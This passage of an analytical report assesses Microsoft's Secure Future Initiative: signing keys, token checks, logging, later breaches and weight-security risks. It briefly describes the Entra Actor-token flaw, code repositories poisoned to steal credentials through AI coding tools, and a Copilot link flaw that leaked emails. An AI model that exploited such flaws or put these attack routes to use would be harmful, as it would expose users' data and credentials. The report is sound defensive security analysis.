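Progress on checking tokens has been slower. A standard library checked 73% of Entra tokens for Microsoft's own applications in September 2024, 90% in April 2025 and 94% in November 2025. The objective, however, was for 100% of applications to use the library, and Microsoft reports the percentage of tokens, which can be much higher than the percentage of applications. If a company had 1,000 applications and 50 busy ones handled 94% of all tokens, it could report 94% even if only those 50 used the library. The other 950 might still have a flaw like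 the one in Microsoft's mail service. Microsoft's true position is probably much better than that, but the published figure doesn't rule it out.

A standard check of a token's signature and issuer would accept a well-made forgery signed with the right stolen key, so Microsoft also has an objective for "stateful" validation, in which a service compares the token with a record of what the identity system issued, much as Google does. In November 2025 Microsoft reported "high coverage for critical tokens" without giving a percentage or defining "critical".

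Microsoft also promised to divide its keys more finely, so that one stolen key would give access to less. Its progress note reads, in part, "Scope limited for sensitive keys". This could mean that each sensitive key now gives access to only a few things, or that Microsoft has divided only a few of the sensitive keys.

### Permissions, devices and logs

Microsoft's reports mention just-in-time access mainly in connection with source code and the systems that build software. By September 2024, Microsoft had removed permanent administrator rights from the people who manage its code projects and cut the lifetime of one common type of access credential to seven days. It had begun reviewing everyone's access to those systems every 180 days, roughly the interval the EU code sets for reviewing access to model weights. It had also built a system that looks for permanent access to live services and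 removes it automatically where possible.

In November 2025 Microsoft said that administrators of its engineering systems had to request just-in-time access. It described permanent access as "reduced", which implies that some remained. Practical 365, a trade publication, found similar claims in the 28-page April report, where Microsoft said it had "reduced" access to its code-signing services and "significantly reduced" the number of administrators. Microsoft gives no figures for these reductions, so they could be anywhere from modest to nearly total.

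Microsoft does have something close to a two-person rule for code. Its repositories require a minimum number of people to approve a change, though the company does not say how many. Developers must also prove they are physically present before making most changes to live products, which stops an intruder who has only a stolen password or token. This requirement covered 81% of production code branches in April 2025 and "nearly all" changes by November.

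Microsoft has also given staff hardened computers for work on live services. It handed out more than 15,000 in the three months before the September 2024 report. By November 2025, all access to production systems required a locked-down device. The company's summary of its November 2025 report, also called *Securing our future* (2025), says it had also moved higher-risk users to locked-down virtual desktops. Microsoft already uses something similar to hardened workstations for ordinary cloud services, but the Frontier Governance Framework says only that it will "likely" require them for critical models.

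Missing logs were the biggest gap in the investigation of the stolen key. Microsoft set a two-year minimum for keeping security logs and had applied it to its identity systems by September 2024. The Board's rule counts the two years from the end of a key's life, so it can require keeping logs much longer. If Microsoft had kept logs for only two years, records of the April 2021 crash would have been gone before the State Department noticed the intrusion, but those from July and August 2021, when Storm-0558 was still on the corporate network, would have survived.

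The difference shrinks if Microsoft now replaces its keys often, because a key that lasts a few weeks expires soon after anyone uses it. Microsoft also says the logs cover the whole life of its current keys. Elsewhere in the company, the logging work was unfinished in November 2025. Six of seven major categories of logs met the minimum retention standard, and 72% of services used the standard format.

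Microsoft also made more of its audit logs available to customers without a premium licence and extended the free retention period from 90 days to 180.

Finally, Microsoft tracks how well it separates its systems from one another. Its measure, "cross-boundary credential isolation", covers passwords, certificates and other secrets that someone could find in one environment and use to enter another. Microsoft reported about 94% isolation for April 2025, 98% for November 2025 and 98.7% for July 2026, so the unisolated share fell from about 6% to 1.3% in 15 months. That is good progress in closing the kind of route Microsoft thinks Storm-0558 took, from a corporate account to a secret that should have stayed in the signing environment.

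### The Board's recommendations

Microsoft has published two documents that map its work to the Board's recommendations. A one-page chart from May 2024 lists its objectives beside groups of recommendations (Microsoft, 2024). An appendix to the September 2024 report gives a status for each recommendation.

The appendix covers 17 recommendations, one more than the 16 that Microsoft usually says apply to it. Microsoft marked two as complete, both on security culture, and 13 as in progress. For the other two, on notifying victims, it wrote "Eager to collaborate". The appendix also sorts the recommendations differently from the chart, for example listing number 4 under audit logging instead of Microsoft's security culture. Microsoft's summaries of the three later reports contain no updated statuses. In November 2025 the company instead mapped the initiative to a general cybersecurity framework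 from NIST, the US standards institute. This may be more useful to customers, but it makes following up on the Board's work harder.

The table below therefore relies on the most recent statement about each measure. "Reported done" means only that Microsoft says it has finished.

| What the Board recommended or criticised | Microsoft's latest statement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Keep signing keys in isolated systems, ideally in hardware | In hardware for both identity systems, in the public and US government clouds (September 2024) | Reported done for those clouds |
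| Failure to replace old keys | Automatic replacement in the same clouds (September 2024) | Reported done for those clouds |
| Missing check on tokens | Standard library checks 94% of Entra tokens for Microsoft's applications (November 2025) | Partly done |
| Watch access to keys for misuse, including by insiders | Alerts on any interaction with signing key systems (September 2024) | Reported done, without results |
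| Keep key records for the key's life plus two years | Two years for identity systems; six of seven log categories company-wide (November 2025) | Partly done |
| Give customers six months of free logs, including the provider's own access | 180 days for Microsoft 365 (September 2024) | Partly done: nothing on Microsoft's own access |
| Provider security practices: limited privileges | Just-in-time access for administrators of engineering systems (November 2025) | Partly done |
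| Provider security practices: secure devices | Locked-down devices for all production access (November 2025) | Reported done |
| Provider security practices: separation of systems | 98.7% credential isolation (July 2026) | Partly done |
| Publish a plan with specific timelines | 28 objectives, almost none with a public date | Partly done |
| Consider delaying new features | Security comes before "all other features" (May 2024), but no named delays | Not reported |

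The three rows on provider security practices match the Board's wording less closely than the others. Microsoft's chart lists limited access and secure devices among its responses to the Board's recommendations on those practices. Separation of systems belongs in the same group because the Board wanted providers to isolate their keys.

On this evidence, Microsoft has dealt best with its most embarrassing failure, the theft of a signing key. Its statements about limiting what employees can access are weaker, because they often report a reduction without saying how much access remains.

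### Where the objectives stood in July 2026

In July 2026 Microsoft reported for the first time that it had finished some of the objectives. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), the web page introducing the full report, says three have reached their target state, three are nearing completion and 12 have made significant progress. The page does not name the objectives in each group, give a total or describe the rest. The two earlier reports grouped the objectives similarly, as the company's April summary and Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) show.

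| Report | At target | Nearing completion | Significant progress | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | None listed | 5 | 11 | 12 |
| November 2025 | None listed | 5 | 12 | 11 |
| July 2026 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 10, if the total is still 28 |

It is unclear how many objectives are neither finished nor far advanced. The objective-by-objective list in Microsoft's November 2025 report has 29 rows because the networks pillar had gained one, but the report's summary still counted 28. Microsoft warns that objectives "might shift over time". If the total is now 29, 11 objectives are neither finished nor far advanced.

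The totals have moved slowly. In April 2025, 16 objectives were nearing completion or had made significant progress. Fifteen months later, 18 had reached that stage or were finished. The remaining objectives may be the hardest, and an objective can improve a lot without changing groups, as credential isolation may have done. But more than two years after Microsoft declared security its top priority, about a third of the objectives had not made significant progress by the company's own assessment.

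The November list gives some idea of which ones lag. The move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers was then in "early planning". Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) says the company has since set a goal of converting its critical products and services by 2029, one of the few public dates in the initiative.

The July summaries cover sign-in, isolation and a good deal of work on using AI to find software flaws. They contain no new figures for signing keys, token checks, just-in-time access, hardened workstations or log retention, so the latest numbers or statements on these come from 2025 or earlier.

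### Why the percentages are hard to compare

The most impressive number from July 2026 is that phishing-resistant sign-in now protects 99.97% of "user/device pairs" at Microsoft. Employees sign in this way with something like a physical security key that won't work on a fake website. A pair is presumably one person on one device, so someone with a laptop and a phone counts twice.

If there were a million pairs, 99.97% coverage would leave 300 unprotected. Microsoft doesn't publish the number of pairs, so the real figure could be higher or lower. It also doesn't say whose pairs are unprotected. Storm-0558 needed only one engineer's account in 2021, so one unprotected laptop belonging to an administrator of the signing systems would matter far more than 300 phones with no access to anything sensitive.

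Microsoft has also changed what it counts. In April 2025 it reported that 92% of "employee productivity accounts" were protected. In November it reported 99.6% of "employees and devices", and in July 2026 it switched to counting pairs. The unprotected shares were 8%, 0.4% and then 0.03%, but they can't be compared directly because each is a share of something different.

The choice of unit can change the result. Suppose a company has 100,000 employees who each use three devices, making 300,000 employee-device pairs. If 99.97% of the pairs are protected, 90 are not. If those 90 belong to 90 different people, only 99.91% of employees are fully protected, and three times as many people are at risk as the percentage of pairs suggests. The gap would be wider if employees had more devices. This doesn't make Microsoft's figure misleading, and pairs may be the best unit because an attacker can exploit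 a person's least protected device. But a reader can't tell how much of the improvement since April 2025 comes from better security and how much from better counting.

Safer sign-in also doesn't solve every problem with stolen accounts. In 2021 Storm-0558 reused a genuine token captured after the engineer had signed in, which a security key doesn't prevent. The remedy is to tie each token to one device, so that it fails anywhere else. Microsoft promised this "token binding" in 2023, but it doesn't state what share of tokens has it in its September 2024 report or its summaries of the later reports.

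Changes of scope can also make progress look worse than it is. Microsoft fixed 73% of cloud vulnerabilities within its target times in April 2025 and 72% in November. It had widened the programme in between, so its performance probably improved despite the small fall. In 2023, however, Microsoft promised to halve the time that fixes took. The percentage fixed within target times doesn't show the average time, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft kept that promise.

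Microsoft gives other figures without a total to compare them with. It says it has cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources, but not how many are still public or how many should not be. It reported removing 730,000 applications in May 2024 and gave the same number again that September. By July 2026 the total was 1.4 million. Removing that many old applications gives attackers far fewer targets, but customers would learn more from the number that remain.

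Microsoft could fix most of this with little effort. It could report each objective in the same unit every time, publish the total from which each percentage is calculated, and restate old figures whenever it changes a definition, as companies do in their financial accounts. Publishing the number of user/device pairs would not help an attacker find the unprotected ones.

### No measure for model weights

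None of the initiative's published objectives is about protecting AI models. The September 2024 report does not mention model weights or the systems on which Microsoft trains its models. Its only direct link to AI security is the deputy for AI in the list of appointments. Microsoft's November 2025 list of objectives and its summaries of the April 2025 and July 2026 reports do not mention model weights either.

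Microsoft often mentions AI in other roles. It describes using AI to find flaws, publishes advice on securing customers' AI agents, and says its AI development now includes dedicated security and safety reviews. The July 2026 summary comes closest to describing protection for model weights. It presents a hardware security module built into Azure's servers as a way to protect cryptographic keys for "cloud and AI workloads". The module could help keep encrypted weights safe in storage, but Microsoft doesn't say it uses the module for its own models.

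In an interview that Microsoft published in 2025, Yonatan Zunger, then the deputy for AI, described his job as thinking through what could go wrong with AI and preparing responses to incidents. His team also tests generative AI software before Microsoft releases it. The interview does not cover who can access the model weights. Controlling that access may be the responsibility of the deputy for Azure or of Microsoft AI itself.

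Some of the company-wide objectives probably apply to the weights. If Microsoft counts its training clusters as production systems, the people who log in to them need locked-down devices, and the clusters' logs should be kept for two years. But companies often treat research environments as development systems, with looser rules so that researchers can experiment. Microsoft could remove the doubt by stating which environments hold its unreleased weights and whether the initiative's standards apply there.

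### A new security chief and fewer staff

In February 2026 Microsoft replaced Charlie Bell, the executive who had launched the initiative. *Microsoft Overhauls Security Leadership as AI Expands Enterprise Attack Surface* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Hayete Gallot returned to the company to run security and that Bell moved to a role overseeing engineering quality. Both report to Satya Nadella, the chief executive.

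Gallot soon made larger changes. The Information reported in July that Gallot had directed more teams to build AI security products, made cuts to some traditional ones and replaced several senior executives. TMTPost's *微软安全部门裁员数百人*, a short Chinese news item that cites other reports, said that at least eight executives had been replaced and that the security division had cut several hundred jobs. Microsoft was also cutting about 4,800 jobs across the company that month, Betz (2026) reported in *Microsoft cuts 4,800 positions, insists jobs 'not being replaced by AI'*. It is unclear whether that total included the security jobs.

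These reports are mainly about Microsoft's business as the world's largest seller of security software. Gallot is responsible for how it builds and sells those products. Protecting Microsoft itself is a separate job, and a company can drop a product that sells badly without weakening its own defences. In the September 2024 report, that job belonged to the chief information security officer, Igor Tsyganskiy, and the deputies. The deputies reported to him on risk as a council, and he reported to the senior leadership team.

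Microsoft defends itself with many of the security products it sells. Entra, which customers pay for, is also the system whose signing keys and token checks the initiative has spent years repairing. The scanning system MDASH likewise searches Microsoft's own code. The job cuts could slow the remaining repairs if they reached the engineers who maintain Entra's signing service, but they would make little difference to Microsoft's own security if they fell on sales staff or on a product it does not use itself. Neither The Information's account nor TMTPost's identifies the jobs, and Microsoft's July summaries do not give the number of people now working on the initiative. Its last published figure, from November 2025, was the equivalent of 35,000 full-time engineers.

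## What incidents and outside investigators have shown

Security researchers, journalists and governments have documented several other security failures at Microsoft. Some happened before the initiative and others during it, so outsiders can compare Microsoft's progress reports with events the company did not choose to publicise.

### A leak by AI researchers

The case closest to AI development began in July 2020, when Microsoft's AI research division posted a link on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The link let anyone download the division's open-source models for recognising images. It also gave access to the rest of the storage account, which held 38 terabytes of private files, according to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. The files included backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords to Microsoft services, secret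 keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. At one byte per weight, MAI-Base-2 would take up less than a tenth of the 38 terabytes.

The link contained a "shared access signature", which gives anyone who has the link access to a storage account. Whoever creates such a link decides what it opens, what its users may do and when it expires. This one opened the whole account and allowed people to change or delete files as well as read them. In October 2021 somebody extended its expiry date to October 2051, although Microsoft recommends that such links last an hour or less.

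Administrators had little chance of noticing the link. The creator's browser signs it, so Azure has no record that it exists, and the storage account still looks private. Even a fully accurate access control list would not have revealed the leak, because the link worked for people who were not on it.

The permission to change files would have let an attacker replace the published models with altered copies. The file format allowed a model to carry malicious code that would run when a researcher loaded the model. Neither Wiz nor Microsoft reports that anyone did this.

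Wiz told Microsoft about the link on 22 June 2023, while the company was still investigating how Storm-0558 had got into its customers' mail. Microsoft disabled the link within two days. Microsoft (2023) said publicly that September that the leak had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the passwords Wiz found, unless they no longer worked. Microsoft also disclosed that its own scanner had detected the link, but the finding was marked as a false positive. It said it had fixed the cause and widened the scanner's search.

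Microsoft did not say whether anyone besides Wiz had used the link in the three years it was public. It may not know, because Azure records the use of such links only if somebody has turned on logging for that storage account.

The initiative began a few months later. Its work on isolating credentials should make passwords found in a backup less useful for entering other systems. It would do less to stop a researcher from accidentally sharing too much, an easy mistake for people who regularly give outsiders very large files.

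### Midnight Blizzard and the old test account

The Russian intrusion that the Board cited but did not investigate also started with an oversight. The hackers got in through an old account in a test environment. They used "password spraying", which means trying a few likely passwords on many accounts, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems*. Microsoft's security team detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024 and attributed it to Midnight Blizzard, a group working for Russia's foreign intelligence service.

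The hackers had broken into senior executives' email in November 2023, the month Microsoft announced the initiative. On 8 March 2024, eight weeks after detecting them, Microsoft said it was still trying to remove them from its systems, Fortune (2024) reported. By then they had used information from the first break-in to reach some of Microsoft's source code and internal systems, and had tried to get into customers' networks with stolen access data.

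Microsoft handled the disclosure better than its explanation of the stolen signing key. It announced the intrusion within days of detecting it, and in March it reported the access to source code in a blog post and a regulatory filing. When it expanded the initiative that May, Microsoft said it was including lessons from the attack.

Several of the initiative's controls would have helped. Phishing-resistant sign-in defeats password spraying because a correct password is no longer enough. Removing unused accounts and applications leaves attackers fewer targets, but finding them all is difficult. A forgotten test account may not belong to any current user or device, in which case it would not affect the share of user/device pairs that Microsoft reports as protected.

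### Another missing check on tokens

In July 2025 Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, found a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's system for managing organisations' accounts. It could have given an attacker control of nearly every organisation's accounts in the system. The flaw closely resembled the mistake that had let the hacking group Storm-0558 into government email two years earlier.

Microsoft's services sometimes need to act for a user, for example when the mail service searches a company's directory. Mollema's *One Token to rule them all* describes the undocumented "Actor tokens" they use for this. Entra signs an Actor token, and the service places it inside a second, unsigned token that names the user. An old directory service accepted the pair without checking that both tokens belonged to the same customer. Mollema could therefore get a genuine Actor token in a private test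 account and use it to pose as an administrator at any other customer. The only likely exceptions were customers in separate national clouds, which have their own signing keys.

An administrator can create accounts, reach an organisation's email and take control of whatever it runs on Azure. An attacker could also have moved from one organisation to the next through guest accounts. Mollema estimated that someone could have gathered, within minutes, enough information to compromise most of the world's Entra customers. Microsoft would probably have been among the first, because its consultants often have guest accounts with customers. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public vulnerability catalogue, gives it the maximum severity score of 10.

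In both 2023 and 2025, a Microsoft service failed to check that a token came from the customer whose data it opened. The 2025 flaw was easier to exploit because it did not require a stolen key. Moving the signing keys into hardware would not have prevented the 2025 flaw, but Microsoft's standard library for checking tokens might have if the old directory service had used it. It is unclear whether Microsoft's figures for the library's coverage included Actor tokens.

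The result was much better this time. A researcher, rather than an espionage group, found the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days after the first report. It also looked for similar flaws elsewhere and added further restrictions in August.

Microsoft found no sign that anyone had abused the flaw. This is only moderately reassuring, since Microsoft did not log the Actor tokens it issued and the old directory service kept no detailed record of who read its data. An attacker who only read the directory would have left nothing for the victim to find. Changes to accounts usually left records, so a full takeover would have been riskier for the attacker.

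In its first public notice, on 4 September, Microsoft told customers little except that they did not need to do anything. That was true, but SecurityWeek argued that it disguised a far greater threat, and The Stack called the notice "bare-bones". Mollema's account, published 13 days later, showed how severe the flaw had been. Mollema also noted that Microsoft had written about retiring such insecure practices without revealing how many of its services still used Actor tokens.

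Practical 365 made a more serious criticism, that the flaw had gone undetected throughout the Secure Future Initiative. After 2023, Microsoft should have looked first for services that failed to check where a token came from, even though no security programme finds everything and 20 months is a short time to review decades of software.

### Escorts who could not judge the work

The day after Mollema's report, the investigative news organisation ProPublica revealed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's computer systems. The department restricts who may handle its sensitive data. For nearly a decade, Microsoft had worked around this restriction by having "digital escorts", US staff with security clearances, supervise the foreign engineers.

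The escorts took direction from the engineers they were supervising and often knew much less about the systems. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the arrangement, told ProPublica that if a script had a harmless name but did something malicious, the escorts "would have no idea". Several people involved said they had warned Microsoft that the arrangement was risky.

Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who said he had helped develop the idea, replied that there were other safeguards, such as audit logs that could alert Microsoft or the government to a problem. Logs are useful, but they often show sabotage only after it has happened, and someone with enough expertise has to read them.

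Weak supervision was more dangerous because the engineers were in China. Chinese law gives officials broad powers to collect data, and experts told ProPublica that Chinese citizens and companies would find it difficult to refuse a direct request from the security forces. Even an honest engineer might therefore have been pressured to misuse the arrangement. ProPublica exposed a weak control but did not identify any theft.

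Digital escorting resembles a two-person rule, because the engineer can't act without the escort, and it shows how such a rule can fail even when both people are honest. If a company requires a second person to approve changes to a model's weights, that person has to understand the changes well enough to know when to refuse them. The initiative's just-in-time access and locked-down devices don't solve this. They control when and from where people log in, but they don't ensure that the second person can recognise a harmful command.

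Microsoft repeatedly said it had disclosed the arrangement to the federal government. But ProPublica obtained the security plan Microsoft had given the Defense Department, and it did not mention operations in China or foreign engineers. This is troubling for anyone relying on the framework, because even if everything in the plan was accurate, a customer as powerful as the Defense Department could read it without learning who was doing the work.

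Microsoft said by the end of that week that it had stopped using China-based engineers for the Defense Department's cloud systems, according to Slashdot's *How Microsoft's 'Little Workaround' Created a Major Threat to America's Defense Department*, which quotes ProPublica's podcast. ProPublica reported that in August the Pentagon sent Microsoft a "letter of concern" about a "breach of trust" and began investigating whether any of the engineers had compromised national security.

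In September 2025, the Pentagon barred cloud companies from using staff in China to work on the department's systems and required them to keep a record of the maintenance their foreign engineers perform, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had first written that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain or access those systems, ProPublica reported, but the new rules seem to let companies keep using engineers in other countries.

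### Stolen code and malicious software in 2026

On 18 May 2026, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, detected an intruder in its internal systems. The intruder had taken over one employee's device through a malicious version of Nx Console, an add-on for a code editor. From there they copied about 3,800 internal repositories (collections of code and related files), including proprietary source code and configuration data, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026).

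According to ARY News' *GitHub confirms internal breach caused by poisoned VS Code extension* (2026), GitHub's security chief said there was no evidence that customer information stored outside the stolen repositories was affected. This leaves open whether those repositories contained customer information.

GitHub deserves credit for detecting the intrusion itself, but 3,800 repositories are a lot to lose through one employee's device. If the initiative's objective of limiting access to source code covers GitHub, either the employee needed unusually broad access or GitHub had not finished restricting access. Limits on how much data can leave would also have slowed the thief.

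On 19 May, attackers uploaded three malicious versions of durabletask, a public Microsoft programming tool with roughly 417,000 downloads a month, to the site that distributes it. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* reports that three security companies traced the attack to stolen credentials. Microsoft requires several people to approve code changes, but the attackers bypassed that requirement by uploading directly to the distribution site. The malicious versions were removed within hours.

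Seventeen days later, 73 Microsoft repositories went offline in less than two minutes, including durabletask and some samples for building AI applications. One held a tool that customers use to install their software on Azure, and their automated installations stopped working. A Microsoft employee told them the cause was "an internal management issue". Microsoft later confirmed taking the repositories down, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users*. Researchers said hackers had planted malware that stole people's credentials when they opened the code in AI programming tools such as Claude Code.

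*Інструменти Microsoft з відкритим кодом були зламані* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Microsoft described the material as potentially malicious, restored some repositories after checking them and notified a small number of customers. The figure of 73 therefore counts the repositories Microsoft took offline, and far fewer may have contained malware.

The most important question is whether Microsoft had replaced the credentials stolen in May. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*, reported that somebody had forgotten to replace them. OpenSourceMalware was more cautious, calling it plausible that the attackers had never fully lost their access. If they kept some access, Microsoft repeated part of its mistake with the 2016 signing key. Credentials for publishing code are probably harder to track than signing keys, because there are far more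 of them and they belong to many separate teams.

Also in June, the security company Varonis found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could use a specially written link to steal emails and login codes, according to the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026). Microsoft patched the flaw, which affected customers' data but did not expose the model's weights.

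None of the public accounts of these 2026 cases mentions unreleased models or the clusters that train them. This is only weak evidence that nobody has reached them, because Microsoft might not notice a theft and might not have to disclose one that it did notice.

### Reading the record fairly

Counting incidents is a poor way to judge a company's security, because some companies are attacked far more than others. A company that stops 99.9% of 10,000 serious attacks a year suffers ten intrusions, while one that stops 99% of 500 suffers only five. Microsoft holds governments' email, so spies probably attack it more often than most companies. Nobody outside Microsoft can calculate what share of attacks it stops, because the number of attempts isn't public.

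Other technology companies have had similar failures. *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the wave of attacks that reached GitHub in May also affected OpenAI and Mistral AI, and that hackers used stolen credentials to take source code from Meta that autumn.

It is more informative to look at who found each problem and how quickly Microsoft dealt with it.

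| Problem | Who exposed it | How long it had lasted | How long Microsoft took to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0558's forged tokens | US State Department | At least a month | Up to 11 days |
| 38-terabyte leak | Wiz | Almost three years | Two days |
| Midnight Blizzard | Microsoft | About two months | At least eight weeks |
| Entra ID flaw | Mollema | Unknown | Three days |
| China-based engineers on Defense Department systems | ProPublica | Nearly a decade | Days |

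Microsoft usually acted quickly once an outsider pointed out a specific problem. It took much longer to remove Midnight Blizzard, but evicting skilled intruders is harder than disabling a link. Outsiders exposed four of the five problems, which suggests that Microsoft struggles to find its own mistakes.

But that proportion is probably misleading. When Microsoft's engineers find a flaw and fix it before anyone exploits it, there is usually no victim or outside researcher to publicize it. The company could have found hundreds of flaws for each one that Mollema or Wiz reported. Publicity also depends on what outsiders can examine. Wiz found the leaked files by scanning the public internet, and Mollema could test Entra from an ordinary customer's account. Neither could have examined an internal list of who may open a file.

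Several of the cases involved something old that Microsoft had not retired: a signing key from 2016, a disused test account, and an outdated directory service. Any company of Microsoft's age has plenty of these, and hackers look for them everywhere. But Microsoft had known about the danger since the first case, and automatically replacing signing keys dealt with only one form of it.

### Outside verdicts on the culture

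Few outsiders have tried to judge whether Microsoft's security culture has changed since the Board called it inadequate. Joyce, the Board member who credited the company with significant effort in 2024, is among the better placed to judge, having taken part in the original review. *Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative Marks Major Progress in Cybersecurity*, from the industry analyst firm The Futurum Group, was also favourable that year, but it follows the progress Microsoft had just reported and so adds little independent evidence.

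Geller (2026) reported in *Accountability, oversight and AI*, written for the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive in September 2026, that Microsoft had overhauled its approach to security after years of embarrassing hacks and that its leaders now saw results. Their view deserves some weight because they can see far more than outsiders, but they are describing their own work, and part of their pay depends on it.

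The critics have better evidence, but it covers less. Practical 365 cited a specific flaw of the highest possible severity, which Microsoft does not dispute. But one flaw cannot show how thousands of engineers normally make decisions, and Microsoft responded to it as one would hope an improved company would. The digital escorts are stronger evidence about culture, because Microsoft kept using them for years despite warnings from people involved. Microsoft set up that system long before the initiative, but stopped using China-based engineers on the Pentagon's cloud only after journalists had written about it.

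## Does a record on email and identity systems tell us about model weights?

Nearly all of Microsoft's public security record concerns email, identity systems and source code. The closest incident to a leak of model weights is its AI researchers' 38-terabyte leak, but the models they had meant to share were already public. No other developer has a direct record on weights either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights anywhere as of December 2025. Anyone judging the framework therefore has to infer how well Microsoft protects weights from its security record in other parts of the company.

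### Why the record might carry over

Microsoft introduces the security measures in its framework by noting that it can add safeguards at every layer because it operates the infrastructure on which it trains and deploys its models. If operating that infrastructure counts in Microsoft's favour, how well it has done so should count too.

The framework also relies on Microsoft's ordinary corporate governance, including internal audit and the board of directors. The Cyber Safety Review Board found a failure of "organizational controls and governance" at the company. The managers who decide how much to spend on protecting weights work within the same organisation.

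There is probably a technical connection as well. Public descriptions of the identity system for the Azure cluster where Microsoft AI trained MAI-Base-1 are hard to find, but OpenAI has described a similar arrangement. Its 2024 post *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* says the company built its research systems on Azure, partly to protect model weights, and used Microsoft's Entra ID as its "identity foundation". OpenAI added its own layers of security on top. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists time-limited permissions for researchers, approval by several people for infrastructure changes, and special controls for unreleased weights.

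Microsoft probably uses Entra for its own clusters too, since it makes the product and relies on it elsewhere. If so, Entra was the outer layer of protection for both mailboxes and weights. The flaw that Mollema found in 2025 is then relevant to weights, because it might have let an attacker into the clusters, though extra layers like OpenAI's might still have kept the attacker away from the weights.

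### Why it might not

Storm-0558 stole its key from a consumer identity system that Microsoft had designed more than 20 years earlier. Microsoft's training clusters use chips that Nvidia wasn't selling in 2023, so forgotten accounts and temporary exceptions have had less time to build up in them. Microsoft created its AI division only in March 2024, nine months after the State Department noticed the intrusion, so many of the people who now handle the weights may never have worked on email or identity.

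The age of the systems explains the old key better than it explains the rest of the intrusion. The missing token check in Microsoft's enterprise mail service dated from a change developers made in 2022. A new cluster can also inherit old weaknesses if people log in to it with the same company accounts they use for everything else.

Another objection is that few people may have access to the weights, and that they may work on unusually well-protected systems. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve customers, gives this some support. Companies tend to train models on uniform, purpose-built clusters that they control tightly, but often serve customers from many kinds of machines in many places, some of them rented. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) similarly concludes that a model used only inside a company is probably no easier to steal than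 a public one, and possibly harder. This is mildly reassuring about MAI-Base-2, which customers cannot yet use.

But the teams to which Microsoft limits access could be large. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), collecting data and training a large model takes so many teams that many people end up with access to the weights. The paper describes a dedicated team that continuously watches who has access and how they use it.

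Other companies may also run some of the machines that hold Microsoft's weights. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* reported that the company planned to offer MAI-Thinking-1 through Fireworks AI, Baseten and OpenRouter. Fireworks AI and Baseten usually run models on servers they manage. If they do this with MAI-Thinking-1, they need copies of its weights, and Microsoft can no longer protect the weights solely by operating the infrastructure itself. They could instead pass customers' requests to Azure, and the weights would stay with Microsoft.

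Microsoft has repaired a good deal since 2023. This is a good reason to discount that year's technical faults, but a weaker reason to discount the Board's findings about management, because management usually takes longer to change than software.

### Signing keys and weights as secrets

Even if Microsoft is equally careful with both, signing keys and model weights need different kinds of protection.

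| | Signing key | Weights of a large model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Under two kilobytes for a common type | About 2.8 terabytes for MAI-Base-2, at one byte per weight |
| Copies | Can stay inside a few hardware devices | Many saved versions from training, and more copies wherever the model runs |
| Who needs it | Software that signs tokens | Researchers who train and test the model, and the chips that run it |
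| How a thief uses it | Sends forged tokens to the owner's services | Runs the model on other machines |
| Recovery | The owner replaces the key and rejects the old one | The owner cannot take the copy back |

Model weights are easier to guard than signing keys in one respect, their size. MAI-Base-2 is more than a billion times the size of a typical signing key. Someone could photograph a key on a screen, or software could accidentally save one in a crash dump, which is how Microsoft thinks the key used by Storm-0558 may have leaked. A crash dump from one server would probably contain only part of MAI-Base-2. Copying the whole model also produces a lot of network traffic, which a company can slow down or set an alarm for.

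Model weights are harder to guard when there are many copies. During training, engineers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints, to compare versions and recover from crashes. Microsoft AI calculated some of MAI-Thinking-1's published scores by averaging three neighbouring checkpoints. A late checkpoint may be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model, so the company has to protect or delete every one. The 2016 key is a relevant warning because Microsoft left it working for more than two years after its planned retirement.

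The initiative's most complete repair would not work for model weights. The hardware security modules that Microsoft planned to put in every new server can keep a signing key from leaving them, but a model's weights have to reach the chips that run the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes a "secure weight module", which is still a proposal. This single tamper-resistant device would store the weights, run the model, and accept only a few kinds of request, such as a question for the model to answer.

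The nearest existing technology is confidential computing, which Microsoft already uses for its signing services. Microsoft's *Confidential AI* presents it as a way for customers to protect their models even from the cloud provider. It is unclear whether Microsoft uses it for its own model weights. According to the research agenda, such protection is useful but was not built to withstand sustained attacks by the most capable groups.

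Stolen signing keys and stolen model weights differ most in what happens after the theft. A stolen key is useful only against services that trust it, so the thief risks exposure with every use. The State Department caught Storm-0558 through such use. The group kept trying the key after Microsoft had disabled it, and according to the Board, those attempts helped Microsoft determine the extent of the intrusion. Someone who runs a stolen model on their own machines sends nothing to Microsoft and leaves no trace of that use in customers' logs.

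Microsoft could end Storm-0558's use of the key, but it could not stop a thief from using a copy of its model weights. The copy would lose value as better models appeared, which might take a year or more. Microsoft's usually quick response to outside reports is a strength in its record, but it would help much less with stolen weights, because Microsoft would have to stop the copying before it finished.

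### Which failings matter for insiders

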